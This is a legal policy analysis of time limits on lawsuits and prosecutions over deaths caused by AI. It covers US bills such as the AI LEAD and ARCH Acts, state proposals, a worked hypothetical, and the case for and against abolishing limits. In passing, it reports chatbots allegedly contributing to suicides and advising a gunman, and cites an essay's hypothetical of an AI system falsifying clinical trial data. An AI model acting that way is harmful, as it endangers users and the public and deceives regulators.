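The Supreme Court explained the difference between a limitation period and a long-stop in *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014). CTS, an electronics company, ran a plant in Asheville, North Carolina, where it stored toxic solvents, and sold the land in 1987. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency told people living there that their well water was contaminated, and they sued two years later. North Carolina had a ten-year long-stop that ran from the defendant's last act, so the claims had expired in 1997.

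The residents relied on a 1986 federal law on hazardous waste. In pollution cases, it overrides state limitation periods and starts the period when the claimant knew, or should have known, that the pollution caused the harm. The justices held, by seven votes to two, that it does not also override state long-stops. Congress had written "statute of limitations" in the law and never "statute of repose", although an expert report it commissioned had treated the two as separate obstacles and recommended that states adopt a discovery rule for their limitation periods and repeal their long-stops. The justices also reasoned that a long-stop can end a claim before it exists, which does not match the law's description of a period in which someone may bring a suit.

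Under this decision, if Congress passed a generous discovery rule for state claims over AI and mentioned only limitation periods, state long-stops would probably still apply. Families in Indiana would then lose their state claims ten years after the product was delivered, even if they had only recently learned the cause.

### Penalties and prosecutions

Unless Congress has set another period, the federal time limit for seeking civil penalties is five years from the date the claim first arose, under section 2462 of title 28 of the US Code. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), a unanimous Supreme Court refused to delay the start until the government discovered the violation, even in a case of alleged fraud. The justices reasoned that agencies, unlike injured people, have investigators and legal powers for finding wrongdoing. The government would normally have until 2032 to seek a penalty for a safety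 breach in 2027, whether or not anybody had noticed the breach.

Claims for state penalties have their own time limits. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* explains that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. California's default time limit for claiming a penalty owed to the state is one year. If that default applies to the new act, the attorney general will have much less time to seek a penalty than a bereaved family will have to sue.

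Criminal limits vary more. Most federal crimes that do not carry the death penalty have a five-year limit, but Congress removed the limit for certain terrorism offences that cause death or create a foreseeable risk of it, including some deliberate attacks on computers. A developer at fault for weak safeguards would probably face the five-year limit. California allows three years for involuntary manslaughter. Florida has no limit for a felony that results in a death, which could matter if prosecutors there bring charges over a shooting at Florida State University. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, the prosecutors are investigating whether ChatGPT helped the accused student, who allegedly killed two people.

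### Timing in the chatbot death suits

Time limits have not been a central dispute in the best-known suits over chatbots and suicide, mainly because the families sued quickly. Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies in October 2024, eight months after her son Sewell Setzer died. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI four months after he died in April 2025.

The early argument in Garcia's case was about how the law should classify a chatbot, and the company's defence did not rely on a time limit. The judge allowed product claims to proceed in 2025. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that those claims were based on the app's design, not on the ideas it expressed.

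The parents of Juliana Peralta, a thirteen-year-old in Colorado who died in November 2023, came much closer to the deadline. Colorado generally allows two years for a wrongful death claim, and they sued Character Technologies in September 2025, less than two months before the second anniversary of her death. Families may need that long because the evidence is often in a private chat history that they find late or never manage to open. A California family that finds the messages three years after a suicide would have to show that its case resembles *Fox* more than *Norgart*, and in Texas the claim would normally have expired.

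### The AI LEAD Act

The most developed federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which would create a federal right to sue AI developers for negligent design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous defects. Section 303 would give claimants four years to sue from the discovery of both the harm and its cause, the same period that Durbin and Hawley outline in their summary. The bill has no long-stop, so if a model released in 2027 caused deaths whose cause was discovered only in 2068, the families could sue until 2072.

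Two tolling rules extend the period further. One pauses it for people under eighteen and for people whom mental illness or intellectual disability prevents from making decisions about their legal rights. The other pauses it from the filing of a complaint against a developer or deployer until the court's final judgment "in the case". (A deployer is someone who uses or operates the AI system, such as a hospital or a bank.) It is unclear whose complaint counts. If any complaint over the same harm does, one family's lawsuit would pause the period for all the others, and a suit against the wrong company would preserve claims against the right one. Developers would argue that the rule protects only the person who filed. Even then, it would help a claimant whose first suit failed for a procedural reason after years in court.

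The bill also lets the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue, but only the US attorney general can seek civil penalties. The four years run from discovery by "the claimant", which the bill defines broadly enough to include a government. Federal officials who learned of a defect in 2038 could therefore seek a penalty until 2042 for conduct in 2027. The general five-year limit would not stop them, because it does not apply when Congress sets a different period. A court might decide that officials should have discovered the defect sooner, but they would still have far more time than the *Gabelli* rule allows.

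State long-stops would not end the federal claim either. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, so Indiana's ten-year limit would still end a claim under Indiana law, but the family could bring the federal claim, which has its own deadline. This avoids the problem in *CTS*, where the federal law changed the timing of state claims without creating a claim of its own.

Companies can sometimes shorten a deadline by contract. American courts often enforce terms that require a customer to sue within a year, although Texas rejects contractual periods shorter than two years and Florida rejects any shortening. Section 201 of the bill makes terms unenforceable if they waive a right or unreasonably limit liability, which would probably apply to a short filing deadline in a chatbot's terms of service. Most victims of a large disaster would never have agreed to any terms, so the rule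 matters less to them than to users.

Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025 (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*), and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). It expires when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley or someone else would then have to reintroduce it. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft with similar liability rules (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026).

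Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, by 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. For that reason, the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

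### The ARCH Act and its companion

The Future of Life Institute published its AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act, or ARCH Act, in July 2026. The bill has no legal force until a state adopts it. It treats building and releasing the most capable models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that American courts have long applied to blasting with explosives. The developer would be liable for a catastrophe even if the model had no defect and the developer took every precaution.

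That choice affects which time limits apply. State long-stops for products generally apply to claims about defective products, and a claim under the ARCH Act does not require a defect. A developer in Texas could still argue that its model is a product, but the families would have a good argument that the long-stop does not cover their claim. Their main time limit would be the bill's six years from the discovery of the injury, and the five-year cut-off would also apply to harm from published weights.

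The bill also has a vaguer limit that could work like a long-stop. Liability extends to every large developer in the "chain of development", including the maker of a base model that others later adapted. The chain excludes anyone whose contribution was so "temporally or functionally remote" that no reasonable judge or jury could find it a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to count it. A company that trained a base model in 2027 would surely invoke this exclusion if it were sued over a disaster in 2045. The outcome would depend on how much of the base model remained in the later one, so nobody could know the deadline in advance.

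The bill's definition of a catastrophe also includes a time limit. One way to meet the definition is 100 deaths, either in a single event or from the cumulative operation of one developer's models over twelve months. A diagnostic model that contributed to 60 deaths a year for ten years, 600 in total, would never meet this threshold. Unless the harm met another threshold, such as 500 serious injuries in a year, the families would have no claim under the bill however promptly they sued, though they would keep any ordinary claims under state law.

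The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, contains no limitation period. It makes the most capable models products for all purposes of a state's product liability law, so that law's deadlines would apply to claims about them. Those claims would face a fifteen-year long-stop in Texas, a ten-year long-stop in Indiana, and none in California. The bill preserves negligence and other existing claims, but in Texas those would face the same long-stop once the model counted as a product. Passing the bill unchanged could therefore shorten liability for AI disasters, even if the legislature wanted to extend it.

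The bill would require developers to keep safety records, including test results, incident reports and logs of a model's behaviour, for at least six years after releasing the model. If a developer cannot produce these records, the court may assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. A developer could lawfully destroy the records of a model released in 2027 in 2033, when the Texas long-stop would still have nine years left. The bill does not make clear whether a court could assume the same about records lost after the six years.

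### State bills without a deadline

Legislators in three states introduced closely related bills in early 2026: the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026), the Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026). All three cover generative AI and "high-impact" systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure. They would let people sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care over design, warnings or promises about safety. They would also presume that a product is not defective if the company followed a list of testing and disclosure practices.

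None of the three proposed laws sets a limitation period or a long-stop. They supplement existing state law, so existing deadlines would apply. In Illinois a wrongful death claim normally expires two years after the death, and in Maryland three. Vermont allows two years from discovery of the death, rather than of its cause. If an investigation took four years to identify an AI system's role in a death, families in all three states would generally be too late to sue unless a court accepted an exception, for instance because the developer had concealed that role.

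The Illinois long-stop would probably not apply to the new claim, because it covers only strict liability and these bills require proof of carelessness. The Vermont bill might also allow more time by making a violation an unfair and deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law, where the usual limit is six years. But Vermont's courts tend to choose the limit by the nature of the harm, so a family suing over a death might still get only the shorter limit for deaths.

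All three bills also require a claimant alleging a defective design to show what the developer knew or should have known when the product left its control, and that a safer design was feasible. If a model were released in 2027 and the case tried in 2040, that proof would depend on the state of AI research thirteen years earlier. If a model never leaves the developer's servers, a court would first have to decide when, if ever, it left the developer's control.

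A companion bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Product Liability Act* (2026), has the same synopsis as the Design Requirements Act. The Senate sent it to a subcommittee on AI and social media in February 2026. Any bill the Illinois legislature has not passed will lapse when its term ends in January 2027. Vermont and Maryland legislators introduced their bills in sessions that have already ended, so supporters would have to reintroduce any that failed.

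### Illinois SB 3444

A rival Illinois bill, SB 3444, would remove liability for some disasters instead of setting a time limit on claims. Developers of the most advanced models would not be liable for the death or serious injury of a hundred or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. They would also have to publish safety and transparency plans. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the protection extends to cases where a model helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

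SB 3444 and the ARCH Act both use a threshold of a hundred people, but with opposite effects. An accident that killed ninety people would fall under the ordinary liability rules. If it killed 110, the developer would be liable under the ARCH Act even if it was not at fault, but would usually not be liable at all under SB 3444.

A family that tried to prove recklessness would still face the ordinary two-year limit, which is short for that task. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the standard sets the bar "very low" for companies and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil, of Touro University, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement.

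OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that it would reduce serious risks and still let people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it and backed SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and independent audits and make developers liable for certain harms to children. According to CBS News, the Illinois Senate had until 15 May 2026 to vote on both bills. By November, Tam was listing Illinois among the states with new rules for the most advanced models, citing its requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. That requirement is closer to what Anthropic wanted than to SB 3444.

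### The latest proposals in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by AI agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) also describes it as a draft.

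If Congress creates a new right to sue without setting a time limit, section 1658 of title 28 sets a limit of four years after the claim arises. For most cases, that section does not define when a claim arises. Lower federal courts have often used the date of discovery, but in *Rotkiske v. Klemm* (2019) the Supreme Court refused to read a discovery rule into a debt-collection law because Congress had not written one. Trahan could avoid that argument by copying the AI LEAD Act's wording.

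Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to companies that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to install reasonable safeguards. MeriTalk's account mentions no new time limit. The bill was still a proposal on 9 November, when the law firm Dickinson Wright published *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

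The existing hacking law allows private suits only within two years of the act or of the discovery of the damage. If the new bill keeps that rule, its deadline would be the shortest federal one among these proposals, and discovering the damage would be enough to start it. Hawley has said that such an agent could crash a hospital's emergency room. The hospital would discover the damage within minutes, and would then have two years to find out whose agent caused it and sue. The five-year limit would ordinarily apply to criminal charges.

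### A model released in 2027 and a disaster traced in 2038

The proposals are easiest to compare on a single hypothetical case. A company releases a commercial model and publishes its weights in March 2027. In June 2029 another firm publishes a substantially modified version. In January 2034 an attacker uses that version to kill 400 people, and in June 2038 investigators trace the attack to the model and identify both firms. The comparison assumes that each proposed law was in force throughout and that the victims' families could not have learned these facts sooner.

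Under the EU directive, the ten-year long-stop for the original model ends in March 2037, fifteen months before the families know whom to sue. The long-stop for the modified version ends in June 2039, so they have one year to sue the firm that modified the model, even though their three-year limitation period would otherwise last until June 2041.

The directive's wording also gives the families an argument against the original developer. For a substantially modified product, the ten years run from the date it became available in its modified form, and the text ties that date to the product, not to a particular company. If the original model counts as a component of the new version, the families could argue that both firms face the June 2039 deadline. They could add that a licence allowing anyone to modify the weights amounts to consent, which the directive treats as a form of control. The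 developer would reply that ten years had passed since it released the only product it made. A survivor whose illness from the attack emerged slowly could have until March 2052 to sue the original developer, or until June 2054 to sue the other firm.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the period ends in June 2042 for both firms if "cause" means the role of these particular models. The firms might argue that it means only the use of an AI system. If newspapers had reported in 2035 that the attacker used one, a court could decide that the families should have discovered the cause then, and the period would end in 2039. The EU directive avoids this dispute by requiring knowledge of the defendant's identity before the period starts. The AI LEAD Act does not mention the defendant's identity.

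The tolling rules could extend the deadline much further. If the families sued the modifying firm in June 2039 and the court entered judgment in June 2043, a broad reading of the rule on pending cases would let them sue the original developer until June 2046. A child who was turning two when a parent died in the attack could sue until January 2054, four years after turning eighteen.

Even if the families sued in time, they would still have to establish who is liable. The bill frees a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change does not count as one if the developer authorised or reasonably anticipated it. A developer that published its weights under a permissive licence had authorised and anticipated changes, or come close to doing so. The same definition could help the firm that modified the model, because a deployer takes on a developer's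 liability by making a substantial modification. The families would then have to argue that the firm was a developer in its own right because it produced the new version. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes a Congressional Internet Caucus event where panellists warned that liability may be harder to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model.

The ARCH Act could leave the families with nobody to sue. Its five-year limit on harm from the original weights ended in March 2032, twenty-two months before the attack. The modified weights came out in June 2029, so their limit had five months left at the time of the attack. But the bill covers only companies that have carried out a training run above a threshold, provisionally 10²⁶ computing operations. Modifying an existing model usually takes far less computation than training it, so whoever modified the weights may be exempt.

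The families could try to sue the original developer under the bill's general rule, which makes developers strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm" from their models and has no five-year limit. The definition of the chain of development expressly includes companies that released weights. But courts usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one, and the five-year limit would achieve almost nothing if families could avoid it this way. If either firm is liable, the six-year period ends in January 2040 on a literal reading, because the families knew of the deaths at once. If "injury" is read to include its cause, the period ends in June 2044.

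Existing law is harsher in Texas, where the families' time to sue ran out in January 2036. The deadline could be the same in California, because an attack that kills 400 people gives everyone reason to suspect wrongdoing the day it happens. But a California court that followed *Fox* would give the families until June 2040.

| Law | Last date to sue the original developer | Last date to sue the modifying firm | Main doubt about the date |
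|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | March 2037 | June 2039 | Whether the later date also applies to the original developer |
| AI LEAD Act | June 2042 | June 2042 | When the families should have discovered the cause; whether one suit pauses the time for others |
| ARCH Act | No claim, because the deaths came after March 2032 | No claim if its training run was below the threshold; otherwise January 2040 | Whether the general rule escapes the five-year limit; whether "injury" includes its cause, which would give June 2044 |
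| Texas, current law | January 2036 | January 2036 | Whether an exception applies, such as the pause for children |
| California, current law | January 2036 or June 2040 | January 2036 or June 2040 | Whether a court follows *Norgart* or *Fox* |

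## The case for no time limit after deaths caused by AI

Nobody prominent appears to have proposed abolishing every time limit on claims over deaths caused by AI. The nearest proposals would remove the long-stop but keep a limitation period. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act sets no long-stop for models that stay under the developer's control, but families would have only six years from discovery to sue. Tsalidis (2026), who wrote the Act, defends strict liability in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* on the ground that one failure could do harm that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". In *Neurotechnology & the law*, Lambert wants Britain to "eliminate the current ten-year limitation on liability" for neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity), whose effects on children may be slow and hard to see. That limit is the British long-stop,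 so the limitation period would remain.

The case for having no time limit has to draw on other parts of the law. Legal systems already allow some prosecutions and lawsuits however old the events are, and the argument is that the same rule should apply to a company whose product kills hundreds of people. Campaigners have made similar arguments about other mass deaths. Hyangyeop Kwon, a South Korean lawmaker who sponsored a bill on the killing of civilians around a 1948 rebellion, said that "there can be no statute of limitations for victims of state violence", according to Asia Business Daily. South Korea's justice minister has asked parliamentary leaders to give priority to a bill that would remove both civil and criminal time limits for crimes of state violence, according to the ministry's *법무부장관, 더불어민주당 원내대표 및 신임 법제사법위원회 위원장 등 예방* (2026).

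### Crimes and claims that never expire

Some countries already have no time limit for prosecuting murder. The United States has none under federal or state law. Germany abolished its limit in 1979 after years of argument over Nazi crimes, Japan did so in 2010 and South Korea in 2015. France, however, has a limit of twenty years. Supporters of the Japanese and South Korean reforms argued that a family's loss does not shrink with time and that DNA can identify a killer decades later. The DNA argument also applies to AI, since investigators may need years to connect a disaster to a particular model.

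The United Nations' *Convention on the Non-Applicability of Statutory Limitations to War Crimes* (1968) requires its parties to remove time limits on prosecuting war crimes and crimes against humanity. It has 56 parties, which do not include the United States, Britain, France, Germany, China or Japan. Mexico and Peru accepted it only for crimes committed after they joined. The Council of Europe's *European Convention on the Non-Applicability of Statutory Limitations to Crimes against Humanity* (1974) has the same purpose, but it did not gain the three ratifications it needed until 2003. The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, is better evidence of wide agreement. It sets no time limit for the crimes it covers and has more than twice as many parties as the 1968 convention.

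These treaties cover prosecution and punishment and give bereaved families no right to sue. In *Órdenes Guerra v. Chile* (2018), however, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Chile could not use civil time limits to block compensation claims by relatives of people whom the Pinochet dictatorship had murdered or made to disappear.

Legislatures have abolished civil time limits most widely for child sexual abuse. Victoria did so in 2015, and Australia's other states and territories followed. Scotland removed its three-year limit in 2017, the US Congress removed the limit on a federal claim in 2022, and Maryland abolished its limit in 2023. The main reason was that survivors stay silent for so long. An Australian royal commission found that the survivors it heard from had taken almost 24 years, on average, to tell anyone.

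Laws that remove the time limit on abuse claims help supporters argue for doing the same with AI, because the defendant is often an institution. A church or school that carelessly failed to supervise an abuser can be liable, and these laws remove the time limit on that claim too. A developer whose weak safeguards let a terrorist use its model is in a roughly similar position, since someone else did the deliberate harm.

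These defendants still have some protection after abolition. A Scottish judge must stop a case if the defendant shows that a fair hearing is impossible. Australian courts can also halt unfair trials, but the High Court made such orders hard to get in *GLJ v Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church for the Diocese of Lismore* (2023). By three votes to two, it let a woman sue over an assault that she said a priest had committed in 1968, although the priest had died in 1996.

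The closest precedent involving a commercial product comes from South Korea. Companies there began selling disinfectants for household humidifiers in 1994, and people breathed in the chemicals. In April 2011 a Seoul hospital reported a rise in severe, unexplained pneumonia among pregnant women, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Government Also Bears Liability*. Health officials traced lung damage to the disinfectants the same year. Asia Business Daily's *Humidifier Disinfectant Classified as a 'Disaster'* reports that 5,942 of the 8,035 people who had applied by November 2025 were recognised as victims.

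In December 2025 the government decided to abolish the long-stop for these victims' claims. The National Assembly passed a complete revision of the relevant act in March 2026, making companies and the state jointly liable. Asia Business Daily's *Transition from "Relief" to "Compensation" for Humidifier Disinfectant Victims* does not mention the long-stop among the changes, so it is unclear whether the final text abolished it.

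Nobody meant to kill these people, and for seventeen years nobody connected their illnesses, so the case resembles a hidden flaw in an AI system more closely than any murder does. A court had jailed the former head of the leading seller for negligence, so President Lee Jae-myung overstated the problem when he complained of "a reality where no one has taken responsibility", as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. The case is a weaker model for private claims, because the Supreme Court had already held the state partly responsible in 2024, and the government was therefore partly giving up its own defence when it gave up the long-stop.

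### Why AI deaths might deserve the same rule

A time limit can reward defendants for staying silent when they hold the evidence. The Future of Life Institute says in the findings of its product liability bill that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to establish liability after harm occurs.

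Lunt and Samuel (2026), in *UK Trends and Developments*, describe how the same imbalance works against people injured by medical products. When a claim is close to the long-stop, the company can argue about the date instead of the defect, which weakens the claimant's position in settlement talks. Group claims may never get going, because many members run out of time before they see a lawyer. Lunt and Samuel, who work for a firm that represents injured people, ask only for a 25-year long-stop. But they think the present rule achieves finality "at the cost of denying compensation" to people who could not have sued earlier, and that objection applies to any fixed date.

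In English law, if a defendant deliberately hides a relevant fact, the limitation period normally starts only when the claimant discovers it or could reasonably have discovered it. Parliament excluded the ten-year long-stop on strict product liability claims from that rule. A manufacturer that knows of a lethal defect and hides it for ten years therefore escapes strict liability, though the victim's family could still try to prove negligence.

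Supporters of abolition would argue that an exception for concealment, which would keep the long-stop for honest companies, is not enough. They would say that a family needs the developer's internal records to prove that the company hid anything, and a court may dismiss the case before ordering the company to hand them over. They would add that a developer can benefit from ignorance without hiding anything, for example if nobody at the company examines the logs that would connect a model to a series of deaths.

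Survivors may also be unable to sue. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that a catastrophic AI harm, whether abrupt or gradual, would exceed any single state's capacity to provide remedies. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* notes that a catastrophe could leave no functioning legal system, or nobody alive to use one. Removing the time limit would not help after an extinction, but it could help survivors of a disaster that closes a country's courts for a decade.

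Korean families have waited much longer than that. Between 1948 and the years just after the Korean War, police and others killed residents of Haenam county whom they accused of being leftists or collaborators. For decades the victims' relatives lived under governments that had no interest in the truth. South Korea's Ministry of Justice had appealed in two suits over such killings solely because the claims had expired, and it has dropped those appeals. It plans to withdraw the same defence in 826 more suits, brought by 13,198 people, according to its *과거사 피해자 권리구제 확대...소멸시효 장벽 사라진다* (2026). In January 2026 the full bench of the Supreme Court also ruled for relatives of people killed or injured in the Gwangju uprising of 1980, LexBlog reports.

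Legal systems can deal with shorter interruptions by pausing time limits instead of abolishing them. In *Hanger v. Abbott* (1867), the US Supreme Court held that limitation periods had stopped running while the Civil War kept Northern creditors out of Southern courts. New York's governor paused legal deadlines for 228 days during the pandemic in 2020. Pausing, or tolling, works well if the interruption has a clear beginning and end and the limit is an ordinary limitation period. It usually doesn't work against a long-stop, so the risk that courts will close is mostly an argument against long-stops.

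The remaining argument is that a time limit can weaken a developer's incentive to prevent deaths. Suppose a model in industrial equipment has a flaw with a 1% chance each year of killing 400 people, and the equipment will run for thirty years. If courts would award $10 million per death, a disaster would cost the developer $4 billion, so the flaw has an expected cost of $40 million a year, or $1.2 billion over thirty years. Fixing it for $600 million is clearly worthwhile. But if liability ends after ten years, the developer's expected cost is only $400 million, and it saves money by leaving the flaw alone.

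The ARCH Act's five-year cut-off for published weights would create the same calculation with an earlier date. This part of the argument depends on how much real companies weigh liability that distant, which is a separate question.

### Three versions of an open-ended window

Under full abolition, neither a limitation period nor a long-stop applies. After the chemical-plant leak of 2031, families could sue in 2035, before the inquiry had traced the cause, or in 2070. Nobody would have to argue about when the families should have suspected wrongdoing, the question that decided *Norgart* in California. Abolition would mainly help people who knew enough to sue but held back, perhaps from grief or because the company under suspicion employed half the town. But families could also wait for the result of someone else's test case and sue decades later, when the developer might have thrown away records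 it had no reason to keep.

Abolishing the time limit entirely helps less in cases of latent harm, because most people who have a diagnosis and know its cause have strong reason to bring a claim. The exceptions are people like LF, the Frenchwoman whose three-year limit started to run while her illness was still developing.

A discovery rule with no long-stop keeps some pressure on families to sue once they know the facts. The Netherlands already has this rule for fault claims over injury and death, and the AI LEAD Act would adopt it in the United States. The rule gives families nothing new if a model kills people soon after its release and the cause is plain, because only the limitation period matters to them. But if a hidden flaw first kills people after the EU's ten-year long-stop has passed, their families gain a strict liability claim they would otherwise lack.

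Much depends on which facts start the period. If a legislature removed the long-stop but started the period when the injury is discovered, as the ARCH Act does, claims over disasters that are hard to trace could still expire before anyone learned the cause.

This version matters most when harm is latent. It would have saved the claim of Hans Moor, the Swiss asbestos victim, who sued seventeen months after his diagnosis. Some slow harms from AI may be harder to notice than a tumour. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a study of emotional harm from chatbots, describes harms that arise only through long use and without the user's awareness, such as manipulated opinions and weakened emotional judgement. If someone harmed this way never recognises the injury, the limitation period may never start, and a discovery rule would then have the same effect as abolishing the time limit. If the person dies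 by suicide, the developer could argue that the family saw the change years earlier and should have asked about the chatbot then.

A third possibility is to remove the limits only when deaths pass some threshold. Nobody seems to have drafted such a rule for AI, but politicians and companies have suggested casualty thresholds for other purposes. The ARCH Act and Illinois SB 3444 both use 100 deaths. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government, with a judge's approval, block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A threshold would restrict open-ended liability to the worst events. It would also have some precedent in criminal law, where scale can help make a murder a crime against humanity.

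After a sudden disaster the dead are usually counted quickly, but the total can change. Suppose the gas leak kills 97 people on the day and three more die of their injuries over the next four years. If the time limit is removed only when at least 100 people die, the first 97 families would not know whether their claims could expire until the hundredth death. By then an ordinary two-year limit would have passed, and the legislature would need to have specified whether the hundredth death reopens their claims. A careful lawyer would ignore the threshold and sue early. The developer would have a strong incentive to dispute the cause of a single death, because the time limit on all the other claims would depend on it.

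Deaths are much harder to count when the harm is latent. Statisticians might show that a model's misjudgement of a drug caused about 300 extra cancer deaths over twenty years without being able to say which patients would have lived. Each family would have to prove the total, including strangers' deaths, and a legislature would have to decide whether to accept a statistical estimate as proof. The ARCH Act's twelve-month count would not work here, so the rule would have to count every death from the same flaw, whenever it occurred.

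A threshold also treats equally bereaved families differently. A mother whose son dies after months of conversations with a chatbot has lost as much as a mother whose son dies alongside 99 others. The best defence of the distinction is that large disasters take longer to investigate and may overwhelm the courts, but that doesn't fit a disaster whose cause is known within a week.

Criminal time limits rarely depend on when the offence is discovered, so legislatures that want to allow more time for prosecution usually lengthen the fixed period or abolish it.

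### How far the comparison with murder goes

A team under Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, concluded that ChatGPT had told the accused Florida State University gunman where to find the most students and what type of gun to use. Uthmeier said that if a person had given those answers, "we would be charging them with murder", CBS News reported.

The difficulty is that a chatbot cannot stand trial. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would bar anyone from naming an AI model as a party to a case and stop developers from blaming the model's autonomy. Claims must therefore rest on the company's own conduct, and claimants have generally not alleged that a company set out to kill. Adam Raine's parents alleged product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to National Law Review's *The Dark Side of AI* (2025). They called his suicide "the predictable result of deliberate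 design choices", which is far from alleging an intention to kill.

Ramakrishnan has proposed that if a model acts in a way closely analogous to an intentional wrong or a crime, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This would make an old claim easier to prove, but the developer would still be liable for carelessness, so the case would be no more like murder.

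Intent matters to time limits for both moral and practical reasons. Someone who kills on purpose knows it from the start and has little moral right to the protection of a time limit. But an engineer who chose a bad safety setting in 2027 may not learn for thirty years that it killed anyone, and by then may be unable to explain the choice.

Supporters of having no time limit can reply that the rules on murder reflect the gravity of a death, whatever the killer intended. Some existing law supports this view. England has no time limit for manslaughter by gross negligence, and Florida has none for felonies that cause death, including manslaughter through culpable negligence. Japan's 2010 reform doubled the time limits for lesser crimes that cause death, including professional negligence, so lawmakers there treated the death itself as a reason for more time.

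But the same reform removed the limit only for killings that can carry the death penalty. Germany also keeps a limit for negligent homicide, and South Korea's 2015 law covers murder but not negligent killing. The English rule gives the argument only limited support, because English law has no general time limit for theft or fraud either. Most of these legal systems allow more time when someone has died, but remove the limit only for the worst intentional killings.

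Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk* compares AI executives to drunk drivers, which is a closer comparison than murder. It argues that executives should be prosecuted because they knowingly endanger other people for profit. One of its examples is an AI system that falsifies clinical trial data and gets a dangerous drug approved. Japan still sets a time limit of twenty years for prosecuting dangerous driving that causes a death.

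Even when a killing is intentional, the victim's family seldom has unlimited time to sue. In Germany and England, a murder victim's family faces the same civil limits as other bereaved families. Florida is an exception, because a 2010 law lets relatives sue for wrongful death over a murder or manslaughter at any time. But the law applies only to intentional wrongs and only to suits against "a natural person", so a claim that an AI company was careless would meet neither condition.

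The comparison is strongest when a developer knew the danger. Suppose its tests had shown that a model could help someone spread a lethal virus, and its managers released the model anyway without safeguards. They would have chosen to risk other people's lives, and they could hardly say they were surprised by a claim decades later. A legislature could borrow SB 3444's test of intent or recklessness to decide which claims never expire. Families would have to prove what the managers knew, using records that the company holds.

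## The case for a fixed final deadline

Supporters of a fixed final deadline accept that it will defeat some good claims, but they think that after enough years, the harm done by old lawsuits outweighs the injustice of stopping them. In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the US Supreme Court, asked what could justify depriving people of their rights merely because time had passed, and called the loss "a pure evil as far as it goes". *The Puzzling Purposes of Statutes of Limitation* (Ochoa and Wistrich, 1997) collected the answers that courts and scholars had given and found several of them weaker than judges tend to assume.

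### Why claims expire

Judges often justify time limits by pointing to lost evidence. In a 1944 case about railway workers, the US Supreme Court worried about claims brought after "evidence has been lost, memories have faded, and witnesses have disappeared". Fading memory is a poor reason for a ten-year limit, though, because people forget most things quickly. Ochoa and Wistrich cite estimates that people recall about 60% of what they learn after twenty minutes and about 25% after thirty days. The loss then slows so much that a witness remembers only slightly less after four years than after one. But witnesses also die and companies throw away files, and those losses keep growing over the years.

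Some evidence improves over time, while other evidence is lost. In poisoning cases, scientists get better at showing that a chemical causes a disease, but it gets harder to prove that a particular person breathed it in. AI cases could follow the same pattern. Researchers in 2045 may be able to explain why a 2027 model misbehaved, if somebody kept a copy, but a plant that used it may no longer have a record of the instructions the model received that day. When neither side knew of a possible claim, lost evidence probably hurts the claimant more, because the claimant has to prove the case.

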